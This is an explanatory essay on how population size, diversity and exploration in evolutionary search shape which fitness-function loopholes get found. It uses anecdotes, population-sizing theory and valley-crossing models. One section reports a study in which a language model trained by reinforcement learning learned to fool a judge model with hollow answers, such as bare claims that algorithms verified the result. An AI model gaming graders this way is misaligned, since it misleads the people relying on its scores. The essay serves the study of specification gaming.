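# Population Size, Diversity and Novelty Search: How Exploration Shapes Which Fitness Loopholes Evolution Finds

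## Fitness functions, loopholes and what "more gaming" can mean

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that searches for solutions to a problem by a simplified form of natural selection. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random ones. Each candidate has a genome, the data that encodes it, such as the sizes of a robot's limbs or the connection strengths in the small neural network that moves them. The program scores every candidate and favours the better ones as parents (selection). It copies the parents' genomes with small random changes (mutation) and often splices parts of two genomes together (crossover). The offspring make up the next generation, and the cycle repeats, sometimes thousands of times. Building and testing that many real robots would take too long, so researchers often score candidates in a simulator, a program that imitates the relevant physics.

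The fitness function is the automatic score that determines which candidates breed. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe a researcher who wants a legged robot with a stable gait and measures how far each robot walks before it falls. The stable gait is the intended goal, and the distance stands in for it. The two usually agree. A loophole is a gap between them that lets a candidate score well without meeting the intended goal. A candidate that uses a loophole is an exploit, and one that earns its score by doing what the designer wanted is an honest solution. Selection acts on the score alone, so an exploit and an honest solution with equal scores have equal chances of breeding.

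Loopholes can be in the score or in the simulated world. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to sort cases from across machine learning, though they acknowledge that it is fuzzy. In an older case of the first kind, an evolutionary search for a lens system beat the best known designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because the specification didn't limit thickness. Karl Sims found a loophole of the second kind when he bred virtual swimming creatures in the early 1990s. His simulator's physics produced small arithmetical errors when bodies moved fast, and some creatures propelled themselves by twitching tiny body parts to accumulate these errors.

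The number of candidates a search keeps, how hard it selects among them, and whether it rewards them for being different all affect which of these gaps it runs into. Before asking whether wider exploration means more gaming, we need to define gaming and decide how to measure it.

### Krcah's jumping creatures

Peter Krcah, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, wanted to breed virtual creatures that jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally, a run produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

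Selection would favour a tall, motionless tower because height alone can outscore a shorter creature that jumps. If the centre of gravity lies halfway up the body, a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm scores 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 cm. Any motionless tower taller than 29 cm beats it, and a 40 cm tower scores 20 cm.

The proxy gap is the difference between a solution's fitness score and its value under the intended goal, both measured here in centimetres of jump. The tower's gap is 20 − 0 = 20 cm. The genuine jumper's gap is 14.5 − 7 = 7.5 cm, because its score also includes the starting height of its centre of gravity. A gap alone doesn't make a solution an exploit. It becomes a problem when candidates can rank higher by widening the gap instead of jumping higher.

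Krcah changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scores almost nothing, because its lowest block stays on the floor. Under the new measure, some extremely tall creatures seemed to have improved their jumps nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, and the foot swung up through the air as the body turned over. Because the foot was the "lowest block", the fitness function recorded this as a high jump.

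Both measures rewarded tallness, the first directly and the second as soon as a creature fell over. Under the second measure, a real 7 cm jump has a gap of roughly zero, while nearly all of the somersaulter's score is gap, but no one could tell this from the numbers.

### Telling an exploit from a surprise

An unexpected solution is not necessarily an exploit. The working test is whether the designer, after seeing how the solution works, would accept it as meeting the intended goal. Krcah's somersaulters fail this test, but a solution described by Lehman and colleagues passes. Babak Hodjat was evolving rules for a multiplexer, a device that selects one of several input signals and passes it on. The search returned a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring, but when they checked the solution on every possible input, it was correct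 every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

"Seeing" has to mean more than glancing at the result. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people judged from a single camera view whether a robot claw was holding an object. Training on their judgments produced a claw that only appeared to grasp the object by hovering between it and the camera. The judges accepted this behaviour in the clips, but nobody who knew where the claw was relative to the object would have accepted it.

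Even with full knowledge, the test sometimes gives no clear answer, partly because a designer may accept a result but refuse to use it. For example, a controller for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets, kept the plasma stable by using coils that its engineers had installed for another purpose. (The controller came from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error for a numerical reward, but the same problem arises in evolution.) The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team never to repeat it, because the strain might break the machine. The strategy met the goal as written, but it was an exploit under the physicists' actual goal, which included keeping the reactor undamaged.

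Sometimes the goal doesn't specify how widely a solution must work. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But the circuit depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. It would satisfy someone who only needed it to work on that chip in that laboratory, but not someone who wanted a design to manufacture.

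Experts also disagree about what counts as an exploit. Batra and colleagues removed the rule that ended a simulated humanoid's trial when its torso dropped too low, to see what gaits would appear. The humanoid fell over and slid along on its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an exploited environment and compare it to a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, which Lehman and colleagues had listed as a valid solution. Any count of exploits depends on such judgements, so it is safest to write down what would be acceptable before the run starts.

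### Four things to count

"More gaming" can mean at least four things:

1. the chance that a run finds any loophole at all;
2. the number of distinct loopholes found;
3. the share of the population, or of the stored solutions, that consists of exploits;
4. whether the solution finally delivered is an exploit, and how large its proxy gap is.

These need not rise and fall together. Suppose a designer tries three search methods on the jumping task with the lowest-block score. Each method runs ten times, ends each run with 100 creatures, and returns the one with the highest score. All the figures are invented.

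Method A finds a loophole in five of its runs, and two different loopholes across them. In each of those five runs, exploits fill 80 of the 100 places, and the delivered creature is an exploit with a gap of 60 cm. Method B finds a loophole in nine runs, and four different ones across them, but exploits fill only ten places in each of those runs and most of them are crude. An honest jumper usually outscores them, so B delivers an exploit in only three runs, with a gap of 20 cm. Method C finds the same mild loophole in eight runs. In those runs exploits fill 90 places and the highest scorer is always an exploit, but each exploit overstates its jump by only 10 cm. Honest jumpers count as having no gap.

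| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that find a loophole | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Distinct loopholes over all runs | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Average share of exploits at the end | 40% | 9% | 72% |
| Runs that deliver an exploit | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average proxy gap of what is delivered | 30 cm | 6 cm | 8 cm |

Switching from A to B makes loopholes appear in more runs and in greater variety, but reduces both the exploiting share and the average gap. Switching from A to C makes exploits a far larger share of the population, though they come from fewer loopholes and the average gap falls. Each method is the worst of the three on at least one row. Even for the delivered solution, the ranking depends on whether we measure how often it is an exploit or how much damage it does, since C delivers exploits more often than A but with much less damage.

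Which row matters depends on what the designer wants. Someone debugging a simulator should welcome B. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and almost immediately got suspiciously perfect controllers. They applied so much force that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. His experience contributed to early work on using evolution to test software, where the goal is to find many distinct loopholes. A high share of exploits mostly wastes computing time, because many of the offspring are variants of a cheat. The last two rows matter most to someone about to build the winning design. A designer can also improve those two rows without changing the search, by watching the creatures before choosing one, as Krcah did.

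### What the anecdote collections can show

Much of what people know about exploits in evolutionary search comes from stories that long travelled by word of mouth. To record them, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. The contributors became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. The 32 include misspecified fitness functions and bugs in software or hardware, but also results that are not exploits, namely valid solutions that exceeded expectations and cases in which digital evolution converged on something biologists recognise from nature.

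Dharna and colleagues wrote the sequel, which has 26 anecdotes from more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented first-hand accounts, and the rest come from interviews, blog posts and papers. The sequel has a wider scope, with much of the material concerning reinforcement learning or language models and only a minority of the cases involving evolutionary search. With one exception, it leaves out staged tests, in which researchers build a situation to see whether a system will misbehave. Most of its cases surprised people who were working on something else. It also includes outright successes, such as AlphaGo's famous unorthodox move in its Go match against Lee Sedol.

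These stories are excellent evidence that something can happen. One well-documented somersaulter proves that an evolutionary search can reach that loophole, and later statistics can't overturn that. The stories also record how an exploit worked and what stopped it, which a table of scores would leave out.

The figure of 32 out of 90 can't be read as a rate, because the 90 were already surprises that somebody thought worth sending in. Calculating a rate requires the number of projects, or preferably runs, in which a surprise could have occurred. If the 90 submissions came from 1,000 projects, about 9% of projects produced one; if they came from 100,000, fewer than 0.1% did. The collection would look the same in both cases. Krcah's case has this problem on a smaller scale, because the towers appeared "occasionally" and the published account gives no count of runs.

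It is also unclear which way the bias runs. The organisers wanted striking stories, so the collection excludes runs in which nothing odd happened, which makes exploits look more common than they are. But Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers normally publish the final successful experiment and not the failures before it, so an unknown number of exploits are fixed and never reported. They conclude that the abundance of examples suggests surprise is common. They may well be right, and the impressions of experienced practitioners are some evidence, but the collection cannot establish how common surprise is. They themselves propose a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised.

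Comparing algorithms on this evidence is harder still. The stories come from runs with different tasks, simulators and amounts of computing, and popular methods will supply more stories because more people run them. MAP-Elites, an algorithm that stores the best solution of each behavioural kind, appears repeatedly in both collections. Its inventors, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, co-wrote the first collection with others, and Clune also co-wrote the second, so its appearances are weak evidence of whether it is prone to exploits.

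The closest thing to a comparison comes from Dharna and colleagues, who describe an agent in the dungeon game NetHack that had to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. The agent learned to stay on the first level and eat a monster that causes hallucinations, until a nearby creature took on the Oracle's appearance and the scoring code recorded a success. Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had never found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that their method found it because it explored more deeply. The case is suggestive, but it can't separate the effect of deeper exploration from extra training or luck. Separating them would require running both searches many times on the same flawed score, with the same number of evaluations, and counting how often each finds the loophole.

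## Population size and the chance of finding a rare loophole

The simplest model of a search for loopholes leaves evolution out. Suppose a program generates candidates at random, each independently of the rest, and a fraction p of all possible candidates are exploits. One candidate misses with probability 1 − p, so N candidates all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them is an exploit is therefore

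1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1/100,000, the chance of finding at least one exploit is about 63% after 100,000 draws, 95% after about 300,000 and 99% after about 460,000. The chance is below 100% after 100,000 draws because some runs hit two or three exploits while others hit none. A designer who finds no exploits in a sample can't conclude that there are none, because if exploits made up 3 in every 100,000 candidates, a sample of 100,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

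N is the total number of candidates the program scores, so the chance doesn't depend on how they are divided into generations. A population of 100 that runs for 1,000 generations has the same 63% chance as a population of 1,000 that runs for 100. The larger population needs fewer generations, which saves time if many processors score candidates in parallel, but it uses just as many evaluations.

Suppose the score has four loopholes, and the chances of finding them on a single draw are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. On average, 10,000 draws find 1.7 of them and 100,000 draws find 2.7. Making ten times as many draws finds about one more loophole, as long as rarer ones remain.

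Real evolution departs from this model because offspring resemble their parents. A random creature almost never performs Krcah's somersault, but the offspring of a creature that already has a heavy head on a long pole might well. Resemblance can also lower the chance of finding a loophole, because a population of near-copies keeps testing the same few designs, and 100,000 evaluations can then amount to far fewer independent draws. The value of p therefore changes during the run, and population size affects how it changes.

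### Supply and correct decisions

The classical theory of population size applies to genetic algorithms, which are evolutionary algorithms that usually encode a candidate as a string of 0s and 1s and rely heavily on crossover. Suppose the string divides into m groups of k bits, and each group adds its own amount to the score. In each group, the setting that adds the most, out of 2^k possible settings, is called a building block. Crossover can combine building blocks from different strings into a complete solution, but only if the population contains those blocks and selection keeps them.

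A random group of k bits matches its building block with probability 1/2^k, so a random starting population of n strings contains n/2^k copies on average. With k = 4, a population of 32 starts with two copies on average, and about 13% of such populations start with none. The theory assumes no mutation, so those populations can never acquire the missing building block. If a loophole needs k settings at once, each extra setting doubles the population needed to supply it. A loophole that needs 17 settings appears in about 1 random string in 131,000, which makes it about as rare as the rare loophole in the sampling example.

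A string that contains the best building block for one group can still lose to a string with better settings elsewhere, because selection compares whole strings. Goldberg, Deb and Clark (1992), in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, treated the variation in fitness from the rest of the string as noise. They derived a population size at which the signal from the best building blocks is strong enough, relative to this noise, for selection to favor them over their rivals.

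In 1999 Harik, Cantú-Paz, Goldberg and Miller combined supply and decisions by comparing selection to a gambler who bets one coin at a time. Lobo (2011), in *Idealized Dynamic Population Sizing for Uniformly Scaled Problems*, explains how the model works. The coins are copies of the building block, and the gambler starts with n/2^k of them. Selection repeatedly matches a string that has the building block against one that has its closest rival, and each contest adds or removes one copy. If the count falls to zero, the population has lost the building block for good. If it rises to n, every string has it. Let r be the chance that a single contest goes the right way and x the number of copies at the start. The building block then takes over with probability

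[1 − ((1 − r)/r)^x] / [1 − ((1 − r)/r)^n]

Solving this for the population size, with some approximations, gives

n ≈ −2^(k−1) × ln(α) × σ√(π(m − 1)) / d

where

- n is the population size;
- k is the number of bits in the building block;
- α is the risk of losing the building block that the designer will accept (ln(α) is negative, so the minus sign makes n positive);
- σ is the standard deviation of the score that one group contributes;
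- m is the number of groups;
- d is the difference in score between the building block and its closest rival.

For example, suppose a robot's genome has 84 bits in 21 groups of four. In one group, the setting 1111 exploits an error in the simulator and scores one point more than 0000, the best setting that doesn't use the error. The standard deviation of each group's contribution is also one point, and α is 5%. The formula gives n ≈ 8 × 3.00 × 7.93 / 1, or about 190. A population of 190 starts with about 12 copies of the exploit, which takes over in 95% of runs. With a population of 32 and the expected two copies, it takes over in only about 40%, partly because of noise. The exploit wins each contest only 56% of the time, so two copies are easily lost. If the exploit needed eight bits instead of four, with everything else the same, the population would have to be about 3,040.

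A contest goes "the right way" here when the setting with the higher fitness score wins. The formula doesn't include the intended goal, so a larger population settles more reliably on the higher-scoring setting, even if that setting is an exploit. Lobo gives an example in which half the population starts with each of two settings and the higher-scoring one wins 51% of contests. That setting takes over in 55% of runs with 10 strings, and practically always with 1,000. If it is an exploit, the small population still settles on the honest setting 45% of the time by luck, while the large one almost never does. But if the honest setting scores slightly higher, the large population rejects the exploit more reliably.

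These numbers depend on conditions that real problems rarely meet, as Lobo acknowledges. The groups must contribute separately and about equally to the score, and crossover and mutation must neither create nor destroy building blocks. The formula also overstates the noise later in a run, because the other groups vary less once they have settled. For loopholes, the most serious restriction is probably that mutation can't create building blocks. With mutation, a run can build an exploit that was absent from its starting population, so the time available also matters.

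### Many candidates or many generations

With a fixed budget of evaluations, a larger population gets fewer generations. A budget of 100,000 evaluations allows 10,000 generations of 10 candidates or 10 generations of 10,000. The two are equivalent under independent sampling, but they can be very different for an exploit that develops step by step.

Suppose an exploit requires 40 small changes in a fixed order, each of which raises the score. All offspring descend from the best candidate so far, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the next change. On average, the search then needs the following:

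| Population size | Generations | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,020 | 40,200 |
| 100 | 420 | 42,000 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 63,000 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 400,000 |

Increasing the population from 10 to 100 candidates cuts the number of generations needed nearly tenfold and uses almost no extra evaluations. Most of the extra evaluations are wasted when the population grows from 1,000 to 10,000, because about ten offspring in each generation make the next change and only one is needed. With a budget of 100,000 evaluations, the three smaller populations would usually complete the exploit, while the largest would stop after ten generations with about a quarter of the changes made.

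This example favors small populations because it assumes they never lose their best candidate and never need more than one line of development. It also leaves out takeover time, the number of generations selection alone needs to fill the population with copies of its best member. Even so, a designer who increases the population without increasing the budget may find fewer of the exploits that take many steps to build.

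### Crossing a fitness valley

Some loopholes require changes that raise the score only in combination, and a candidate with just one of them may score worse than its parent. Biologists call this a fitness valley. The population is on one peak, a higher peak is some mutations away, and everything in between is less fit. Selection efficiently keeps a large population on its current peak, which could make the valley harder to cross.

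Only one lineage has to cross, however. van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, analysed a population on a peak where fitness is h, surrounded by genomes with fitness 1. One genome, w mutations from the peak, opens the way to higher fitness. Mutants keep falling off the peak into the valley, where they leave fewer offspring than the genomes on the peak, so their lines soon die out. The wait ends when one of these short-lived lines happens to collect the remaining mutations in time. For a population of n and a mutation rate of μ per bit, the average number of generations until then is roughly proportional to

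1/(w! × n × μ) × (ln(h)/μ)^(w−1)

Doubling the population size n halves the number of generations needed to find the loophole, because twice as many lineages enter the fitness valley in each generation. The total number of evaluations, which is n times the number of generations, therefore stays about the same. As in the sampling model, the chance of finding this kind of loophole depends on total evaluations and hardly at all on population size itself.

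The time needed to cross a valley depends far more on its width than on its depth. If μ is 1/1,000 and the peak is twice as fit as the valley, widening the valley from two mutations to three multiplies the wait by about 230. Making the peak four times as fit as the valley, instead of twice, only doubles the wait for a valley two mutations wide. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield compared their predictions with simulations, averaging 250 runs for each setting, and found close agreement except where the peak had only a small advantage. A designer therefore can't rule out an exploit just because its half-finished versions perform terribly. The number of changes that have to come together is a better guide to how long evolution will take to find it.

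Earlier models treated the population as a single body that must cross the valley together, which would make the wait grow exponentially with population size. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield found such growth only in a narrow range of settings, where mutation is almost strong enough to drive the population off its peak. They also found that populations escape orders of magnitude faster if they can reach the new peak through changes that leave fitness the same. An evolving robot could accumulate changes to its body for many generations without affecting its score, until one more change combined with them to create an exploit.

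*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) extended the theory to the full range of conditions for populations that reproduce without crossover. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) applied those results to a valley with a single intermediate step. In a very small population, the harmful intermediate mutation can spread through the whole population by chance before the second mutation arises. In a larger population, the second mutation usually appears while the intermediate is still rare.

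For a deep valley in a population large enough for this second route, the chance of a successful crossing in each generation is approximately

n × μ₁ × 2μ₂s/δ

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the rates of the two mutations, s is the advantage of having both and δ is the cost of having only the first. Take mutation rates of 5 in 100,000 and an advantage of 7%, which Ochs and Desai used in simulations, and assume a cost of 5%. A population of 1,000 then crosses about once in 143,000 generations, and a population of 10,000 about once in 14,300. Both need about 143 million evaluations.

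The effect of population size changes when a population can improve without crossing the valley. Ochs and Desai added a single mutation that gives an immediate but smaller benefit and rules out the better combination. With this mutation available, the chance of crossing the valley falls and then rises as the population grows. Small populations sometimes cross because the harmful intermediate spreads by luck. This is rare in medium-sized populations, where the immediately helpful mutation usually takes over. In a very large population, that mutation takes longer to spread, and there are enough intermediates for the better combination to appear in the meantime. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* similarly treats valley crossing as extremely rare in a uniform population and much easier in one that already contains several genomes.

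Experiments with evolving programs partly fit this pattern. *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) reports that small and large populations of digital organisms both had an advantage over medium-sized ones in evolving complexity, though the small populations went extinct more often. The large populations may not have needed to cross fitness valleys, because the landscape also had rare paths around them.

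A medium-sized population could be the least likely to evolve the exploit if the exploit is the distant peak and the nearby peak is a legitimate solution, and the most likely if the positions are reversed. Which sizes count as medium depends on the mutation rates and on how much each mutation helps or harms.

### When a larger population does worse

In *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes*, Jain, Krug and Park (2010) tried to explain an experiment in which small populations of *E. coli* bacteria, grown in a complex nutrient medium, sometimes reached higher fitness than populations 50 times their size. They reduced the problem to three genes, each either off (0) or on (1), with every population starting at 000. Switching on the first gene gives the largest immediate gain but leads to 100, a dead end where any further single mutation is harmful. Switching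 on either of the other two gives a smaller gain, but from there a population can climb steadily to 111, the highest peak.

In a small population, helpful mutations are rare enough that one often spreads to every member before the next starts to spread, so chance strongly affects which path the population takes. In a larger population, several spread at the same time, and the one with the largest immediate gain overtakes the rest. In one set of simulations, 11 of 20 populations of 1,000 got stuck at a dead end, compared with 19 of 20 populations of 10,000. After 10,000 generations, the smaller populations were fitter on average.

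This advantage was temporary. The larger populations started out ahead and were ahead again after more than 100,000 generations, because they sooner produce the double mutation needed to leave the dead end. When Jain and colleagues averaged over many randomly generated landscapes, larger populations did better throughout. But small populations had a temporary advantage on between 20% and 30% of the individual landscapes in which the fittest genome differed from the least fit in all three genes.

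These simulations tracked fitness, not exploits, so applying them to loopholes requires deciding which peak represents the exploit. If the exploit is the dead end, a quick gain like Krcah's motionless tower, while real jumping takes several steps to develop, the larger population gets stuck on the exploit more often. If the dead end is instead a mediocre but legitimate design and the exploit is at 111, the larger population is less likely to have found the exploit after 10,000 generations.

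The comparison also gave both sizes the same number of generations, so the populations of 10,000 used ten times as many evaluations. With that many evaluations, a designer could run ten separate populations of 1,000. If each has an 11 in 20 chance of getting stuck, all ten get stuck in only about 0.25% of cases, and all ten avoid the dead end even less often. Ten small runs would therefore almost certainly reach both peaks, while one large run would usually reach only the dead end. This is a good reason to split the evaluations among small runs when looking for loopholes. Splitting them is riskier if the exploit is at 111 and the designer simply builds the highest scorer from the ten runs.

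Chen, Tang and colleagues (2012), in *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms*, proved that on some problems the disadvantage doesn't go away within any practical amount of time. In their problem, TrapZeros, each candidate is a string of n bits. A string that begins 00 scores 2n plus its number of leading zeros. A string that begins 11 scores n plus its number of leading ones, unless those two ones are followed by about (ln n)² more, in which case it scores 3n plus its number of leading ones. The best string is all ones, but strings that begin 00 score higher than those that begin 11 until the long run of ones is complete.

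With 100 bits, for example, a string that begins 00 scores at least 202. A string that begins 11 scores no more than about 122 until its run is complete and at least 323 afterwards. The algorithm creates one mutated copy of each candidate and keeps the best N of the 2N parents and offspring. If the population contains both kinds of string early on, those that begin 00 replace those that begin 11 before any of the latter can complete its run.

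A single random string has a 75% chance of not beginning 00. The chance that none of ten random strings begins 00 is under 6%, and for fifty strings it is less than one in a million. A search with one candidate therefore has a reasonable chance of starting in the right place and climbing undisturbed, while a large population almost always includes strings beginning 00, which can lead the search into the trap. Chen and colleagues proved that very small populations, up to a size proportional to ln n, find the best string often enough that a manageable number of separate runs would succeed. Once the population is at least proportional to n/ln n, the chance of finding the best string in any manageable number of generations is practically zero for long strings.

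If the all-ones string is the rare loophole, this proof is a counterexample to the idea that a bigger population always finds more. The same proof describes a large population that finds the exploit almost every time if the exploit is the all-zeros string. In both cases, the cause is competition within one population. Strings that begin with 11 are plentiful at the start, but the search loses them because it compares them too early with strings that score better.

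TrapZeros is an artificial problem, and the proof covers an algorithm with no crossover and very strict selection. Chen and colleagues suggest that crossover, or mutation that sometimes makes large jumps, could help a trapped population escape. They also cite a contrasting proof by He and Yao that, on some classes of problem, using a population cuts the running time from exponential to polynomial in the problem size. A designer who doesn't know the shape of the landscape can't tell in advance which result applies, but could hedge by splitting the budget between one large population and several small ones.

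## Which loophole is found first

When a fitness function has several loopholes, the one a search finds first depends partly on each loophole's accessibility, or how often the search produces a candidate that uses it. The first one found therefore isn't necessarily the one that gives the highest fitness. Accessibility corresponds to p in the sampling formula and, like p, changes during a run.

Suppose one loophole is worth 10 points and appears in 1 of every 1,000 offspring, while another is worth 1,000 points and appears in 1 of every 1,000,000. A search that scores 1,000 offspring per generation typically finds the first within a generation or two and the second after about a thousand generations. By then the first exploit may have spread through the population, and the individuals that inherited it may be closer to the second loophole or further from it.

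Lehman and colleagues describe an exploit found by GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores them by the number of tests they pass. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort lists, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. This exploit was probably very easy to find, because many small edits can stop a program from producing output and very few correct its sorting.

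The best illustration of accessibility is an experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, though it involves no exploit. They evolved simple robots, with two wheels and two light sensors, to drive towards a light. Evolution set the strengths of the connections from the sensors to the wheels. Watson and Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would rediscover the textbook solution from Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, turning the robot towards the light. Some of their robots backed into the light instead, and others spun towards it in off-centre loops. Spinning occupied a huge part of the genetic space, meaning the set of all possible connection strengths, while the textbook solution occupied a tiny part because it needs a delicate balance between slight turns one way and slight turns the other.

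The spinning robots reached the light, so spinning was a real solution to the task and not a loophole. These robots also kept working at high motor speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often. Since spinning was both better in these respects and easier to find, it is hard to say how much of its success came from being easier to find. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that changes how often a search produces a solution without changing the solution's fitness.

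### Exposure: how often a loophole turns up and pays

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran such an experiment on a language model, using reinforcement learning instead of evolution. The model answered maths problems, and a second model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. The judge's verdict was the only reward. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A judge's false-positive rate for such a pattern is the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern.

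In each training step, the model answers 32 problems eight times each, which makes 256 answers. The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the other seven answers to the same problem and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely in future. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the model would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure:

exposure = 256 × (share of the starting model's answers that show the pattern) × (false-positive rate)

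Exposure is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training. In one run, 2.13% of the model's answers claimed that advanced algorithms had shown the answer to be correct, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems, for an exposure of 3.3. Another pattern, a bare assertion that theorems prove the answer, had a higher false-positive rate of 90% but made up only 0.59% of answers, for an exposure of about 1.4. The claim about algorithms took hold first, at step 60.

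Without intervention, the model produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with worthless strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three starting models so that every pattern appeared once at each level. They could then pair the same judge, with the same false-positive rate, with a model that produced a given pattern often and with one that rarely did.

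The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps. Twenty-four of them covered every combination of four judges, two sets of problems (hard and easy) and three starting models. Another nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

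In all 12 runs where exploitation took hold, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest production rate in only two. In five runs, it had neither.

These 12 runs started from only three models, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent successes. Six more runs, each with its own starting model, partly make up for this. Each had only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one would win while either the false-positive rate or the production rate predicted the other. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training, and the pattern predicted from exposure won in all six runs.

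They also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a designer might do after spotting a loophole. Exposure predicted three of the four winners. In two of the runs, the rule blocked the previous winner, and another pattern took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the same pattern won as before.

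### Thresholds, hard problems and later winners

No pattern in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92. On hard problems, 13 of the runs with planted patterns had at least one pattern above this level, and exploitation took hold in 12 of them, compared with none of the eight runs without such a pattern. This is probably because a pattern needs a few hundred rewards to become common, and one with low exposure doesn't receive that many before the run ends. Lyu and colleagues fitted a formula to their runs in which an exposure of 2 leads to exploitation after about 140 steps and an exposure of 4 after about 70. The threshold may therefore be lower in longer runs. *SimHack* (2026) also predicts when such exploitation begins, and reports that dynamics learned from reference runs carried over to other model sizes, learning rates and numbers of sampled answers.

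All the exploitation happened on hard problems. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the run on hard problems had exploitation and the run on easy problems did not. The judges accepted the worthless patterns equally often on both sets, but GRPO weights each answer by comparing its reward with the rest of its group. An accepted answer gets a weight of 2.47 if it is the only one accepted out of eight, but only 0.54 if six are accepted. An exploit on a hard problem is often the only accepted answer, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, correct answers earn the same reward, so training reinforces the exploit less. The two sets also came from partly different sources, which may explain some of the difference.

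In six runs, counting the follow-ups, a second pattern later replaced the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Some of these later patterns had starting exposures as low as 0.89. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, an answer gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than that exploit, so the false-positive rate becomes decisive. But a pattern can take over only if the model still produces it. In the run where the boast won, the assertion about theorems had the higher false-positive rate but had vanished from the model's answers, so the boast stayed in place.

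The main idea also applies to evolution, where selection can favour an exploit only after the search has produced it and the fitness function has rewarded it. Many fitness functions give a candidate the same score every time, so how soon the first rewarded exploit appears depends only on how often the search produces such exploits. When a simulator has random starting conditions and a cheat works in only some trials, it also depends on how often the cheat is rewarded.

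Competitors matter here too, because selection generally depends on how a candidate scores relative to the rest. A modest exploit stands out when no other candidate can do the task. A population can likewise replace its first exploit with a better one later, but only if it still produces candidates that use the better one.

Neither the figure of 1.92 nor the need for hundreds of rewards carries over to algorithms that copy whole candidates. GRPO adjusts a single model a little at a time, whereas these algorithms can build on one exploit as soon as it appears, although they can also lose it by chance.

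### Evolution strategies and the average score

Evolution strategies are a family of evolutionary algorithms in which the population can serve to estimate a direction of improvement. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version to train language models with billions of parameters. The algorithm keeps one set of parameters, θ. At each step it makes N copies, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves θ towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

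new θ = θ + α × (1/N) × (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N)

ε₁ is the noise used to make the first copy, before the algorithm multiplies it by a scale σ. R₁ is that copy's score, normalised so that the N scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learning rate α sets the size of the move. With one parameter and two copies, the copy with noise of +1 might score 6 and the copy with noise of −1 might score 4. The normalised scores are then +1 and −1, the average of R × ε is 1, and θ goes up by α.

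Apart from the effects of normalisation, this procedure optimises the average score of randomly perturbed copies of θ, not the score of θ itself. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe this target as a smoothed version of the original score. Smoothing almost eliminates a narrow loophole. Suppose an exploit scores 100 points, 1 perturbation in 1,000 hits it, and the other perturbations score nothing. It adds only 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the average. A legitimate improvement worth 1 point adds 0.5 if half of the perturbations have it.

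The same arithmetic favors a broad exploit. If the exploit scores 10 points and a third of perturbations hit it, it adds about 3.3 points to the average, which easily outweighs the legitimate improvement.

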